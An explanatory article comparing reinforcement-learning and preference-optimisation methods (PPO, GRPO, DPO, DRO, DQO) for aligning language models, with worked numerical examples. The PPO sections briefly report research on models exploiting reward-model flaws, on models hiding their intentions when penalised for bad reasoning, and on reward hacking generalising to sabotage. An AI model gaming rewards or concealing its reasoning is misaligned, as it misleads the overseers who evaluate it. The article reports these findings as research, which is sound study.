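# Comparing PPO, DPO, DRO and offline Q-learning for aligning language models with human preferences

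## How a language model is trained on judgements of its responses

Large language models are trained in two broad phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In post-training, engineers adjust the model so that its responses suit the people who use it or pass some test of correctness. The best-known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

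Several algorithms can make this adjustment. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a variant of which was used to train ChatGPT, generates new responses throughout training and keeps several models running. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Direct Reward Optimization (DRO) learn from a stored set of responses and treat each response as one choice. Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO), an offline Q-learning method, also uses a stored set, but it estimates how well a response is going after every token. All four have almost the same mathematical objective, and their advocates disagree mainly about how to reach it.

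### Tokens, demonstrations and comparisons

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "learning", which a vocabulary may hold whole or as "learn" plus "-ing". Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The user's text is the prompt, written x, and the model's full reply is the response, written y. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions.

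A freshly pretrained model mostly just continues text. If asked for the capital of France, it may go on to ask for the capital of Germany (an example from Lambert's 2025 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning fixes most of this. Engineers collect demonstrations, each a prompt with a good response, and train the model to predict the tokens of the response. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it excludes the prompt's tokens. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model then usually serves as the reference model, which later training uses to measure how far the policy has moved.

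Demonstrations are expensive because somebody has to write them well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparing two responses is often easier. Each comparison produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Zeng and colleagues use the example of a student who wonders how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response is a draft of a polite apology with a new deadline. The rejected one is advice to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. For InstructGPT, ChatGPT's direct forerunner, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 demonstrations and gathered comparisons on 33,000 prompts. Its annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

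### Turning comparisons into scores

A preference pair records which response won and nothing about the margin. To get from many such verdicts to a numerical score, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that one beats another at

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73.1 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95 per cent. The same formula follows from assuming that the judge perceives each response's true score plus independent random noise from a standard Gumbel distribution, and picks the response with the higher perceived score.

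Engineers build a reward model by adding a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number, then training it on preference pairs with the loss −ln P(preferred beats rejected). If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.313. If it scores the rejected response 1 point higher, the loss is 1.313 and the correction is stronger.

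The Bradley–Terry model's predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. The model also puts responses in a single order of preference, but a group of annotators may not have one. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three people and three responses. One person ranks the responses 3, 1, 2, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 1, 2, 3. Each ranking is consistent, but two thirds of the group prefer response 1 to response 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. No set of scores can reproduce all three majority preferences. This problem affects DPO, which builds Bradley–Terry into its loss, and PPO whenever its reward model is trained on pairs. DRO and DQO take a score for each response as given, so whether it affects them depends on where the scores came from.

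### The shared objective

With a reward in hand, training could simply make high-scoring responses as likely as possible. That tends to go wrong. A reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it saw in training, and a policy free to wander will find odd responses that it overrates. The policy may also collapse onto a single high-scoring response and lose its variety. Rafailov and colleagues give both reasons for the penalty in the standard objective, which asks for the policy π that maximises

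expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model π_ref, which is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses y that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets the weight of this penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model it started from and leaves it less room to increase reward.

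This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The reference probability of each response is multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with the response's reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The value of the prompt, V(x), equals β ln Z(x) and is the highest expected reward minus penalty that any policy can obtain on that prompt.

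For example, suppose β is 1 and a prompt has three possible responses, of which only A receives a reward.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | ln(optimal ÷ reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.380 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.161 | −0.620 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.108 | −0.620 |

Response A has weight 0.5 × e = 1.359, while B and C keep 0.3 and 0.2. The weights sum to Z = 1.859, division by which gives the optimal probabilities, and V = ln 1.859 = 0.620. B and C have equal rewards, so they stay in their old proportion of three to two. (The figure 0.731 is also the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B. That is an accident of A's having a reference probability of exactly one half.)

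The optimal policy scores higher than two simpler ones. A policy identical to the reference model has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so it scores 0.5. One that always produces A has a reward of 1 and a penalty of ln 2 = 0.693, so it scores 0.307. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.731 and a penalty of 0.111, so it scores 0.620, which is V. With β at 0.1, the optimal probability of A rises above 0.9999, and with β at 10 it is 0.525, close to the reference model's 0.5.

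The later methods depend on the relation in the last column of the table. For every response, β ln(π_opt / π_ref) equals r − V, which is 1 − 0.620 for A and 0 − 0.620 for B and C. The rewards can therefore be calculated from the probabilities under the optimal and reference policies, up to one unknown number per prompt, V.

Z can't be computed directly because it is a sum over all possible responses, and a response of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can take more than 10⁵¹⁰ forms. PPO avoids the sum by sampling responses and improving the policy a little at a time. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so V cancels. DRO and DQO train a network to estimate V.

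### Whole responses and single tokens

So far, a whole response has counted as one action that earns one reward. This whole-response formulation is known as a bandit problem. The token-level formulation instead treats each next token as an action. The state is the text so far, and appending the token produces the next state with certainty. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this kind of problem a Markov decision process.

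The value function V now applies to any partial response and gives the expected remaining reward minus the expected remaining KL penalty. The Q-function gives the same expectation after the policy has chosen a particular next token. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the KL penalty splits into one term per token. If the only reward comes with the last token, the total reward and penalty are the same as before.

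The best policy is also the same whether the method treats the response as a whole or token by token. Suppose that A and B in the example begin with the same token and C with another. The reference model then chooses the shared opening with probability 0.8 and, after it, continues to A with probability 0.625. The value after the shared opening is ln(0.625 × e + 0.375) = 0.729, and the value after C's opening is 0. The best policy raises the first probability to 0.892 and the second to 0.819, and their product is 0.731, as in the table. A whole-response method needs at most one value per prompt, while a token-level method estimates one at every position. These extra estimates give the token-level method a direct means of credit assignment, which is working out which tokens or steps made a response succeed or fail.

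In standard PPO practice, the reward model scores the response as a single unit, but the value network and the updates work token by token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a contradiction.

An outcome reward scores a finished response, while a process reward scores each of its steps. In an example from Lambert's book, a response adds the primes below 20 one by one and correctly gets 77. If it had written 28 + 13 = 42 halfway through and made no other mistakes, it would have ended at 78. An outcome reward would then be zero for the whole response, while a process reward would mark the one incorrect addition. Process rewards are different from values, though the two are easy to confuse because both assign numbers to unfinished text. Lambert notes that the usual step labels record whether a step is correct, which doesn't necessarily mean that it helps solve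 the problem.

### Stored and fresh responses

Offline training uses a fixed set of responses collected beforehand, while online training samples new ones as it goes. Responses are also called on-policy if the current policy generated them, and off-policy if they came from another model or an earlier version of the current one.

The two distinctions usually coincide, but not always. In the original DPO recipe, the stored pairs come from the fine-tuned model that training starts from, so they are on-policy at the first update and become more off-policy with each later one. PPO is on-policy in theory, but large training systems run generation and updating on separate processors to avoid idle time, so the policy has often changed slightly by the time a response is used in an update.

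### Cost, formulation and data

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced DQO in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*. They argued that PPO requires a lot of computation because it uses multiple models and samples extensively, and that DPO and DRO often struggle with multi-step reasoning because they treat generation as a bandit problem. DQO itself is offline. The terms "multi-model", "bandit" and "offline" describe separate properties rather than rival families of methods. The first concerns the computation needed for training, the second the formulation, and the third the data, so every method can be classified on all three.

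The table below includes two more methods. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average, so it doesn't need a value network. Iterated DPO runs DPO in rounds, each using new pairs of responses from the latest policy.

| Method | Models involved (cost) | Formulation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, reference model, reward model, value network | Token-level, usually with one reward at the end | Online |
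| GRPO | Policy, reference model, reward model or automatic check | Whole-response | Online |
| DPO | Policy, reference model | Whole-response | Offline, in pairs |
| Iterated DPO | Policy, reference model, and annotators or a reward model to label new pairs | Whole-response | Fresh pairs each round |
| DRO | Policy, reference model, value network | Whole-response | Offline, scored singly |
| DQO | Policy, reference model, value network | Token-level | Offline, scored singly |

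GRPO is an online bandit method. DRO and DQO are offline, and both train a second network alongside the policy, so "multi-model" applies to them too, though less than to PPO. DPO is classified in the formulation column by its first derivation, but the 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues derives the same loss at token level.

The layout also helps in interpreting experiments. DPO and iterated DPO differ mainly in their data, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of whether fresh responses help. DRO and DQO differ mainly in formulation. Ji and colleagues show that DQO's basic loss becomes DRO's if the response is treated as a single action, but the version they tested adds other techniques, so comparing it with DRO does not perfectly isolate the effect of formulation. DPO and DQO differ in formulation, form of feedback and number of networks, so a win for either is much harder to attribute.

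### Preference and correctness

The reward in this objective can also come from a program instead of people. For a mathematics problem, the program can extract the final answer and compare it with the known one. For code, it can run unit tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks in place of a reward model, commonly giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes RLHF and RLVR as training schemes that can share the same algorithms but differ in the source of the reward. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), RLVR is now the dominant approach for building reasoning models.

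The targets still differ. Lambert contrasts the sum of primes with a request to explain opportunity cost, where a good response must be clear, complete and helpful, and a program has no right answer to check it against. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, observe that many realistic language tasks are of the second kind and still depend on human feedback. Success at one kind of task does not guarantee success at the other. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero model purely on rule-based rewards, and the model reasoned well but mixed languages within a response. For R1, the released model, the company added supervised and preference-based stages to fix the writing.

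The two sources of reward also fail in different ways. A reward model is an estimate, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. A wrong answer is much less likely to get past an answer check, but the check ignores the derivation, so a faulty one that reaches 77 by luck still receives the full reward.

Most of the evidence about multi-step reasoning comes from checking whether answers are correct, even in papers whose title or abstract mentions alignment with human preferences. Ji and colleagues tested DQO on GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems with known answers. The original DPO experiments covered the sentiment of film reviews, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. If DQO beats DPO on GSM8K, that is evidence about school arithmetic and gives little reason to expect DQO to do better at tasks such as writing an email to a professor.

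## PPO: training on fresh responses with several models

Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published PPO in 2017 as a general reinforcement-learning algorithm and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons of an agent's behaviour. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) traces this idea to a 2012 paper by Fürnkranz and colleagues. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained language models using PPO and a reward model trained on human comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues introduced InstructGPT in 2022. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first use of reinforcement learning to train large language models at scale.

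### One training step

PPO's four models are the policy, the reward model, the reference model and a value network called the critic. In *T1* (2026), a paper on training an agent to operate a computer terminal, the critic is a separate model with the same size and architecture as the policy, except that its output layer gives a single number instead of next-token probabilities.

A training step goes as follows:

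1. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, and the system stores the probability of every token it chose.
2. The reward model gives each finished response a score.
3. The reference model computes the probability that it would have given to each of the same tokens.
4. The critic estimates the value at every position in every response.
5. The system works out from these numbers how good each token was, updates the policy and the critic, usually several times, and then discards the batch and samples a new one.

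The score and the penalty combine into one reward per token:

r_t = −β · ln(π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)), plus the reward model's score if y_t is the last token.

Here s_t is the prompt with the response so far, and y_t is the next token. With β at 0.1, if the policy gives a token probability 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token receives a penalty of 0.069. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would receive a bonus of 0.069.

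### From one score to an advantage for each token

A score at the end does not show which tokens deserve the credit. PPO therefore gives each token an advantage, an estimate of how much better the response is likely to do with that token than with whatever the policy would typically have written there. The calculation starts from the change in the critic's forecast when the token arrives:

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

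Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds the later changes too, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each token:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

(The full formula also discounts later rewards by a factor γ, but Yang and colleagues note that nearly all language-model training sets γ to 1.)

For example, suppose a model solves a problem in three steps, each step counts as one token, and there is no penalty. The critic's forecast is 0.6 at the start and rises to 0.7 after a good first step. The second step contains an error, and the forecast falls to 0.1. The final answer is wrong, so the reward is 0.

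| Step | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sound) | 0.1 | −0.225 | −0.6 |
| 2 (error) | −0.6 | −0.65 | −0.7 |
| 3 (follows from the error) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With λ at 0, the error receives almost all of the negative advantage, and the first step receives a small positive one. This depends entirely on the critic: if its forecast had stayed at 0.7 after the error, the last step would have been penalised instead. With λ at 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel, and each advantage is the final reward minus the forecast made just before the token. That estimate is correct on average whatever the critic's errors, but it is noisy. Here it penalises the first step for a later mistake, and averaging this out takes many more samples.

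The choice of λ needs care when responses are long. At λ = 0.99, the final change in forecast has a weight of about 0.00004 at the first token of a 1,000-token response, so that token's training signal depends almost entirely on the critic's forecasts. Many recent systems instead set λ to 1 − 1/(αL), where L is the response's length and α is a constant. The weight then stays near e^(−1/α) at any length, or 0.51 if α is 1.5. *T1* uses λ = 1.

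### Clipping

After the first update on a batch, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ of each token's current probability to its probability at sampling, and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A).

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. *T1* uses the common setting ε = 0.2.

If the policy chose a token with probability 0.30 and a few updates later its probability is 0.39, ρ is 1.3. With an advantage of 2, the unclipped term is 2.6 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, so the minimum is 2.4. The minimum reached that value when the probability reached 0.36 and stays there if the probability rises further, so the objective no longer rewards raising it. If the advantage were −2 and updates for other tokens had raised the probability to 0.39, the terms would be −2.6 and −2.4. The minimum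 would be −2.6, the unclipped term, so the objective would still push the probability down. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move too far in the direction the advantage favours, but still lets the policy correct a move in the wrong direction.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from its own version of a few updates ago, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty limits this total change by penalizing divergence from the frozen reference model.

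The critic learns by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and a target. When λ is 1, the target is the total reward the response receives from the point of the prediction onward.

### What fresh sampling makes possible

The main argument for PPO is that it uses feedback on the current model's responses. Suppose that halfway through training the policy starts ending every email with three apologies. The next batch will contain such emails, and the reward model can give them low scores. A preference dataset collected before training may contain no such emails.

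PPO can also find responses that nobody has written. It needs only prompts, and Xu, Fu and colleagues point out in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) that it generates responses outside the range of the preference data. But PPO can only reinforce what the policy samples. If a problem takes 20 steps and the policy gets each right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about one attempt in 87 succeeds. Yang and colleagues observe that the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps.

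Finally, PPO can use rewards for single steps without any change to the algorithm. The reward formula already allows a reward at every token, so engineers can add a process reward at the token where a step ends. GAE then carries that reward back to earlier tokens. Good step rewards are hard to get, however. Yang and colleagues warn that each added reward gives the policy something new to exploit, including by imitating the look of careful reasoning. They also cite work by Baker and colleagues in which heavy penalties for bad reasoning taught models to hide their intentions.

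### Exploiting the reward model

When PPO searches for good responses, it also finds the reward model's mistakes. Patel imagines a reward model trained only on comparisons between well-written responses, which has learned to tell them apart by their formatting. It may give neatly formatted nonsense a high score, and PPO will then train the policy to write more of it. Xu and colleagues say the usual symptoms are erroneous and overly complex responses. Yang and colleagues also cite findings by Taylor and colleagues that models trained to exploit rewards can go on to more serious misbehaviour, such as sabotage.

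Besides the KL penalty, Yang and colleagues describe two defences. Cooper keeps training the reward model alongside the policy. PURM has the reward model output a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, which shows which responses have uncertain scores.

PPO's defenders also reply that DPO has the same problem. Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO can reach by optimising a reward model trained on a preference dataset also minimises the DPO loss on that dataset. If one of those policies exploits a flaw in the reward model, DPO can reach it too. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of a response missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated missing responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them. However, the theorem covers only which policies the two methods allow, not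 how often training produces a bad one. PPO samples thousands of responses and moves towards those that score best, so it will probably find a flaw in the reward model before long.

### The difficulty of tuning PPO

PPO has a reputation for being hard to get right. Xu and colleagues attribute many of its poor results to bad settings and recommend, among other things, normalising advantages by subtracting the batch's average and dividing by its standard deviation. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) recommends against this. When a policy is nearly as good as it can get, advantages should shrink towards zero and updates should become smaller, but normalisation prevents this. Four advantages of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so tiny differences turn into strong signals, and the token with an advantage of 0.01 is penalised even though it did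 slightly better than expected.

Qi and colleagues tested their changes on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a sound method should score nearly 100%. Standard PPO improved at first and then collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the clipping rule, which limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one rather than the difference between them. With ε at 0.2, PPO stops raising the probability of a token that has gone from 0.001 to 0.0013 but allows another to go from 0.80 to 0.95. A version that limits the difference was stable at λ = 1. They also found that critics predicted values far outside the possible range of 0 to 1, and fixed this by bounding the output.

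Removing normalisation left the training reward about the same and improved scores on held-out competition problems. These tasks had answers that could be checked, while Xu and colleagues also worked on dialogue with learned reward models, so each recommendation may be right in its own setting. Still, experienced users disagree about a basic part of PPO, which is a drawback of the method.

### GRPO: a group in place of the critic

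GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, avoids the critic's problems by comparing responses within a group, often of 8 or 16 to the same prompt. Every token in response i gets the advantage

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The group's average replaces the critic's estimate of how well the policy usually does on this prompt. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes GRPO as combining these group comparisons with the familiar clipped updates and KL penalty. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, GRPO removes a second full-size network, its optimiser state, and its training loss, along with that loss's failure modes.

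GRPO has its own weaknesses. A sound first step in a wrong response gets the same advantage, −0.58, as the error that follows. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. This is common on hard problems. When the policy succeeds 5 per cent of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct response.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, even though the 0.01 difference may be noise. The original loss also has a length bias because it averages over each response's tokens before averaging over responses. An advantage of −0.58 becomes −0.0058 per token in a wrong response of 100 tokens but −0.00058 in one of 1,000, so each token in a longer wrong response is penalized less.

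Most later variants of GRPO fix one of these faults. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. According to *CATPO* (2026), DAPO adds dynamic sampling, which replaces groups with equal rewards, and a loss that counts every token equally. GSPO computes one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. SAPO, according to *AMIR-GRPO* (2026), replaces the hard clipping limit with a gradual one. Many recent recipes for tasks whose answers can be checked also drop the reference model, so they no longer use the objective that PPO, DPO, DRO and DQO share. Qi and colleagues' training objectives, for instance, contain no KL penalty.

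### The return of the critic

GRPO and its variants are still the default in 2026. DeepSeek, for example, used GRPO to train the specialist models that it then merged into DeepSeek-V4. Yang and colleagues explain that GRPO suits language models well because a program can restart from the same prompt any number of times. Extra samples can therefore replace a critic, which takes up a lot of memory if it is full-size.

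Neither reason holds as well for agents, which may spend hundreds of turns on one programming task. Some attempts finish much sooner than others, and training on a group of attempts has to wait for the slowest. By then the policy has changed and the early attempts are out of date. Hou, Li and colleagues therefore went back to a critic and one response per prompt in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their method, SAO, updates the critic twice for every policy update and ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since sampling.

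In a comparison on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, SAO and GRPO both used 128 responses per batch and the same rule for ignoring tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the model's score rose from 23.0 per cent to 27.0 with GRPO and 29.8 with SAO. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, GRPO reached 93.5 per cent and SAO 97.3. A version of SAO with the token rule but without its other changes scored only 94.2, so most of the gain seems to come from training the critic well rather than just having one.

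Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, used SAO in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a news article about the model, one practical reason for the change was that GLM-5.2's tasks ran so long that the team had to cut attempts into pieces. GRPO requires averaging, which was hard to do with these pieces. The terminal agent in *T1* also learned through PPO with a critic.

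*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. Which method did better depended largely on batch size. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses, but GRPO matched or beat it with batches of 1,024 or more. On terminal tasks of up to 64 turns, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. The terminal results rest on one training run per setting. SAO's batch of 128 is in the range where a critic helped on long tasks.

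Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by separating noise from bias. Larger batches average out noise, but they can't fix a critic that is consistently wrong. The expected match between a batch's update and the ideal direction is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B),

where B is the batch size, ν measures the noise and c is the best match that any batch size can achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 0.95 and ν = 1,000. At a batch size of 100, PPO's match is 0.57 and GRPO's 0.29. At 10,000, PPO has 0.80 and GRPO 0.91. Longer tasks add noise, which moves the crossover to larger batches. Measurements on simulated control tasks fitted the formula closely, though Wei and colleagues did not make the same measurements on language models.

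Qi and colleagues also found that a critic can replace the group of responses sampled for each prompt. Their full recipe, with one response per prompt, matched or beat Dr. GRPO with 16 per prompt when both used the same total number of responses. Showing the critic the reference answer improved results further in some cases, and it is harmless because nobody uses the critic after training. The critics in Wei and colleagues' experiments also had this kind of help.

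An ordinary critic may do much worse. *Hista and Numca* (2026) reports that standard PPO critics' estimates shrank towards the average reward for the prompt, so they gave no more guidance on individual tokens than GRPO does. Starting a critic from scratch is also risky. *Li²SAO* (2026) notes that SAO needs large-scale critic pretraining, because otherwise the critic's early estimates are badly calibrated. *T1*'s team trained its critic for one full pass over about 15,000 tasks before training the policy, since a poor enough critic adds noise to the advantages instead of removing it.

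## DPO and DRO: treating the whole response as one choice

PPO approaches the optimal policy by trial and error, raising the probability of sampled responses that score well. DPO and DRO start from the formula for the optimal policy and adjust the model's probabilities to fit it. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calls these approaches policy improvement and policy fitting. Fitting can use responses from any source, because the formula holds for every response. DPO and DRO also treat a response as a single action, so only the probability of the whole response enters the loss.

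Moving closer to the optimal policy does raise the shared objective. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) rewrites that objective as V minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the optimal policy. In the three-response example, the reference model scored 0.5 and V was 0.620. The difference, 0.120, is the reference model's divergence from the optimal policy.

### Deriving DPO

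The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

The last term is the one nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and two responses to the same prompt share the same Z(x). When the expression replaces r for both, the term cancels:

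P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β ln(π_opt(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β ln(π_opt(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The final step is to put the policy being trained, π, in place of the unknown π_opt and apply the loss that engineers use for reward models:

L = −ln σ(β ln(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β ln(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

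Computing this takes four numbers per pair, the probability of each response under the policy and under the reference model.

In the three-response example, with β at 1, the optimal log-ratios were 0.380 for A and −0.620 for B. They differ by 1, the gap between the two rewards, because V cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Before training, every log-ratio is zero, so DPO predicts that A beats B half the time and the loss is 0.693. If A wins 73.1 per cent of comparisons, the average loss reaches its minimum of 0.582 when the two log-ratios differ by exactly 1.

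Rafailov and colleagues call β ln(π/π_ref) the implicit reward. They prove that for any reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. These constants affect neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The update is weighted by σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w), so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly count for more. The weight is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training. It is 0.73 when the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 1, and 0.05 when the preferred response's is higher by 3. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

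A small β allows large changes from the reference model. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1 in implicit reward means a gap of 10 in log-ratio, so the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of about 22,000. Over 100 tokens, however, the log-ratio gap averages only 0.1 per token.

### The case for DPO

DPO turns a reinforcement-learning problem into ordinary supervised training. Rafailov and colleagues attribute some of PPO's instability to leaving the normalising term out of the reward. This does not change the best policy, but it makes the updates noisy, and the value network that compensates can be hard to train. DPO's implicit reward already includes the term.

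Their cleanest experiment used film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward, so they could plot each method's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs, DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Both methods have the same objective, so this suggests that DPO optimised it better.

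For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's version to the human-written one about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. Human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's in 58 per cent of comparisons. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the win rates were 36 per cent for DPO and 26 per cent for PPO.

The PPO baseline is the weak point of the DPO experiments. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model and found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat Pythia-2.8B, which was only pretrained. They compared DPO with the best of 128 sampled responses instead, and DPO did about as well or better. Since PPO's results depend heavily on its settings, the experiments are better evidence that DPO works with little tuning than that PPO can't match it.

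Ease of use was a major reason developers adopted this style of training. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (Faye, Azzag and Lebbah, 2025) lists Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Nemotron-4 among the models trained this way.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. A policy could give A a probability of 0.0731, B 0.0161 and C 0.9108. A and B would then each be about a tenth as likely as under the optimal policy, but the gap between their log-ratios would still be 1. If the dataset compares only A and B, this policy has the same loss as the optimal one.

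Something similar happens in real training, where the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses often both fall. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the fall also occurs on test data.

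Razin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simple setting where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned the models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
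|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

The first row is harmless, since the model still agrees. In the other rows, training a model to prefer one token over another of similar meaning made the opposite meaning more likely.

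The explanation lies in how a model represents tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is the product of that vector with the model's internal state. A DPO update moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, −1). The first number roughly stands for disagreement. "No" and "Never" share it, so it cancels, and the difference is (0, −1). A step of size 1 in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If their probabilities were 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they become 0.75, 0.02 and 0.24. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, as DPO intended, but "Yes" has gained the most. (Training also changes the token vectors themselves, which this example ignores.)

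For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which measures how similar the model's internal states are for the two responses in a pair. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement.

The effect can make training counterproductive. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and worked better than a common remedy, adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses.

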